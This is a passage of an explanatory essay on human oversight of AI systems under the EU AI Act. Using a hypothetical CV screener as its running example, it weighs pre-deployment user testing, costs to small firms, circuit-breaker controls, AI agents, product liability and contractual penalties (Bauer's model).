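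The agency would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm. Developers would start with quick laboratory experiments on members of the public and use the results to improve the design. Next, they would test professionals who do the work. If the results were good, the agency could adopt the algorithm with a plan to keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

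Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. He suggests that federal agencies publish their plans and respond to comments, as they do for new regulations.

Green wrote in 2021 that no policy required tests of people and algorithms together before deployment. On a strict reading, Article 9 of the AI Act will require something similar from providers. His proposal is more demanding, though, because the institution using the system must justify it. A private employer has no obvious equivalent of a city council, but it could easily be required to test its recruiters with the screener before buying it.

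One objection is that officials also make mistakes without the algorithm. If welfare officials wrongly refuse 10% of claims on their own, delaying a better system for two years of experiments would leave many claimants worse off. Green replies that agencies that decline an algorithm can still reform their procedures in other ways. That is true, but those reforms wouldn't necessarily be faster or better. It seems fairer to use the same test to measure how officials perform with and without the system.

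Green also argues that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and could make it harder to oppose. He gives police facial recognition as an example. A regulator that accepted a high hit rate as sufficient proof would miss this problem, so his report begins with whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

### The burden on small firms

Requirements like these could be expensive for small companies, and the European Parliament and Council have already softened several duties for this reason. If a user test costs €20,000, including writing the cases, a software company with ten customers pays €2,000 per customer, while one with a thousand pays €20. A strict rule might therefore strengthen the biggest vendors without improving their products.

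Regulators could make proof less expensive and still require it. They could follow the FDA in asking for a brief rationale where a mistake would do little harm. Trade associations could develop shared sets of test cases, at least for facts such as licences and degrees. Small providers could run tests in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision. AESIA's guide came out of a Spanish pilot of this kind.

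The burden on deployers depends on volume. The test described earlier takes the employer with 8,000 rejections about 22 hours, plus the time to write the cases. A business with only 80 rejections a year would find a test with 60 seeded errors absurd. A sensible rule would let it instead have a second person read every rejected CV, which would take under seven hours and protect its applicants directly.

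Even with these measures, a small provider may delay its launch or give up on a specialised product for which no shared test cases exist. But a wrongly rejected applicant loses just as much when the screening tool comes from a small provider, and lawmakers said they were simplifying the Act without reducing the level of protection. Cheaper tests for small firms are therefore easier to justify than exemptions.

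### Replacing case-by-case review

A different objection is that regulators would be collecting evidence about the wrong control. Matt Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, argues in *The red flag for AI?* that requiring human review before every AI decision is disproportionate. His title refers to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He thinks universal review would likewise forfeit AI's main benefit, which is speed.

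Palmer accepts that AI can repeat one error at great scale, but thinks other controls are better suited to that risk, namely tests before deployment, live monitoring, and "circuit breakers" that automatically halt a system when it misbehaves. He would also let a different AI model review some outputs, and have people check samples according to how much they have come to trust the system.

Baum and Laux give this view some support. They argue that a person who monitors a system and can actually intervene may provide better oversight than one who gives each decision a cursory review. They add that this kind of monitoring under Article 14 may protect people better than the GDPR's apparent requirement that a human take part in each decision.

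A halt rule could work well for the CV screener in some situations. The employer receives about 200 applications a week, and the screener normally rejects about 160 of them. Suppose the software halts all rejections if the week's total reaches 180, which would very rarely happen by chance. If a faulty update makes the screener reject 95% of applicants, the rule will stop it within the week. A recruiter reading one CV after another might take longer to notice the change.

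But the rule would do nothing about the screener's ordinary errors. Eight of its 160 weekly rejections are wrong, and this can continue all year without triggering a halt. A wrongly rejected applicant gains very little by winning an appeal after the vacancy has closed. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, took the opposite position to Palmer in a 2025 resolution that he quotes, which considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

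Palmer concedes part of this. In a small class of decisions that seriously affect a person, he would keep a human who can hear that person and change the outcome. That class probably includes being refused a job, a loan or welfare. His argument is therefore stronger for the many low-stakes uses of AI than for most of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk.

AI agents complicate both positions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse its actions. If an agent sends 500 rejection emails in a minute, a human reviewer can't keep up, and a circuit breaker that trips after the first hundred can't recall them. A short delay before irreversible actions would help both the reviewer and the circuit breaker work.

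Regulators could allow system-level controls where they suit the risk, but would also need evidence that these work. The employer could introduce a fault into a copy of the screener and measure how many applicants it would have rejected before the halt. A second AI model would also need testing, because two models can make the same mistakes. In the discussion of Sirkkavaara's post, Wehrung warns that runtime controls can become overloaded just as human supervisors can become desensitised, which is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

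### Contracts and product liability

Regulators will not inspect most deployers, so contracts between providers and deployers may have more influence on daily practice. An employer buying the screener could ask for the results of user tests, a test mode, exportable logs and notice before any update to the underlying model. In return, the software company could ask for a maximum caseload per recruiter and regular data on missed errors. Brinsa points out that companies settle contractual rights during procurement, long before legal deadlines. A three-year contract signed now will still bind the employer when the oversight duties begin in December 2027.

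Liability for harm gives providers another incentive. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. It gives claimants access to evidence and, in certain cases, lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports the argument that a system could count as defective if it makes effective human oversight difficult. If an insulin pump displayed its warnings where doctors couldn't see them, an injured patient might use that argument.

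A rejected job applicant could not claim compensation under the product liability directive, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not lost earnings or discrimination alone. The applicant would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination law. Product liability will therefore do more to encourage oversight in hospitals than in recruitment.

### How large a penalty would have to be

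A contract could also make a supplier pay when oversight fails. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models how large the payment would have to be. In his model, customers can't see whether a supplier maintains capable human reviewers, especially when the AI is usually right. A supplier that does maintain them can set itself apart by promising to pay heavily for failures, a promise that a supplier without them could not afford to make.

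Suppose the employer pays a contractor to review the screener's rejections, and each error the contractor misses costs the employer €1,000. If the employer can prove only half of these failures, and the contractor pays €1,000 for each proven one, the employer recovers half its losses. To recover them all, it would need at least €2,000 per proven failure, which is the loss divided by the probability of proving the failure. The agreed payment also has to be small enough for the contractor to afford and for a court to enforce.

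Failures are harder to prove if the tool that looks for them uses the same AI model as the system it checks, because both may overlook the same errors. If that cuts the chance of proving a failure from 85% to 57%, the payment has to rise from about 1.2 to 1.8 times the loss to keep the expected payment equal to the loss.

Some courts won't enforce payments for breach of contract that exceed the actual loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts refuse only if the payment is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. Bauer assumes that a court would count maintaining capable reviewers as such an interest only if the payments that companies expect courts to enforce are large enough to identify suppliers who have those reviewers.

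This makes the model circular, with two stable outcomes. If companies expect courts to enforce large payments, good suppliers can prove their quality by promising them, which gives courts an interest to protect. If companies expect only compensation for actual loss, good suppliers can't prove their quality with a promise, and courts see no interest to protect. With the values Bauer chose for England, the tipping point is an expected payment of about 1.8 times the loss. If insurers stop covering AI liability for long enough, suppliers may not be able to afford payments above that level. The market can then tip into the worse outcome and stay there after insurance returns.

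Bauer had a computer check the proofs at the core of the model, so the logic is sound, but the model's relevance depends on its assumptions. He knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human capability as a legitimate interest, and he calibrated the main values instead of estimating them from data. He discloses that he runs a compliance firm. He also finds that companies can limit the damage by drafting their contracts differently. For example, the employer might pay a basic fee plus a bonus for good test results, which would not be a penalty for breach.

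The model's most useful point for regulators and buyers is that penalties have to be large when failures are hard to prove. Bauer assumes that a regulator can verify a reviewer's capability no better than a customer can, but both could verify it by seeding errors. If the contract lets the employer seed errors and count the misses, the employer can prove nearly all the failures in the test, and a penalty only slightly above the loss would be enough for those failures.
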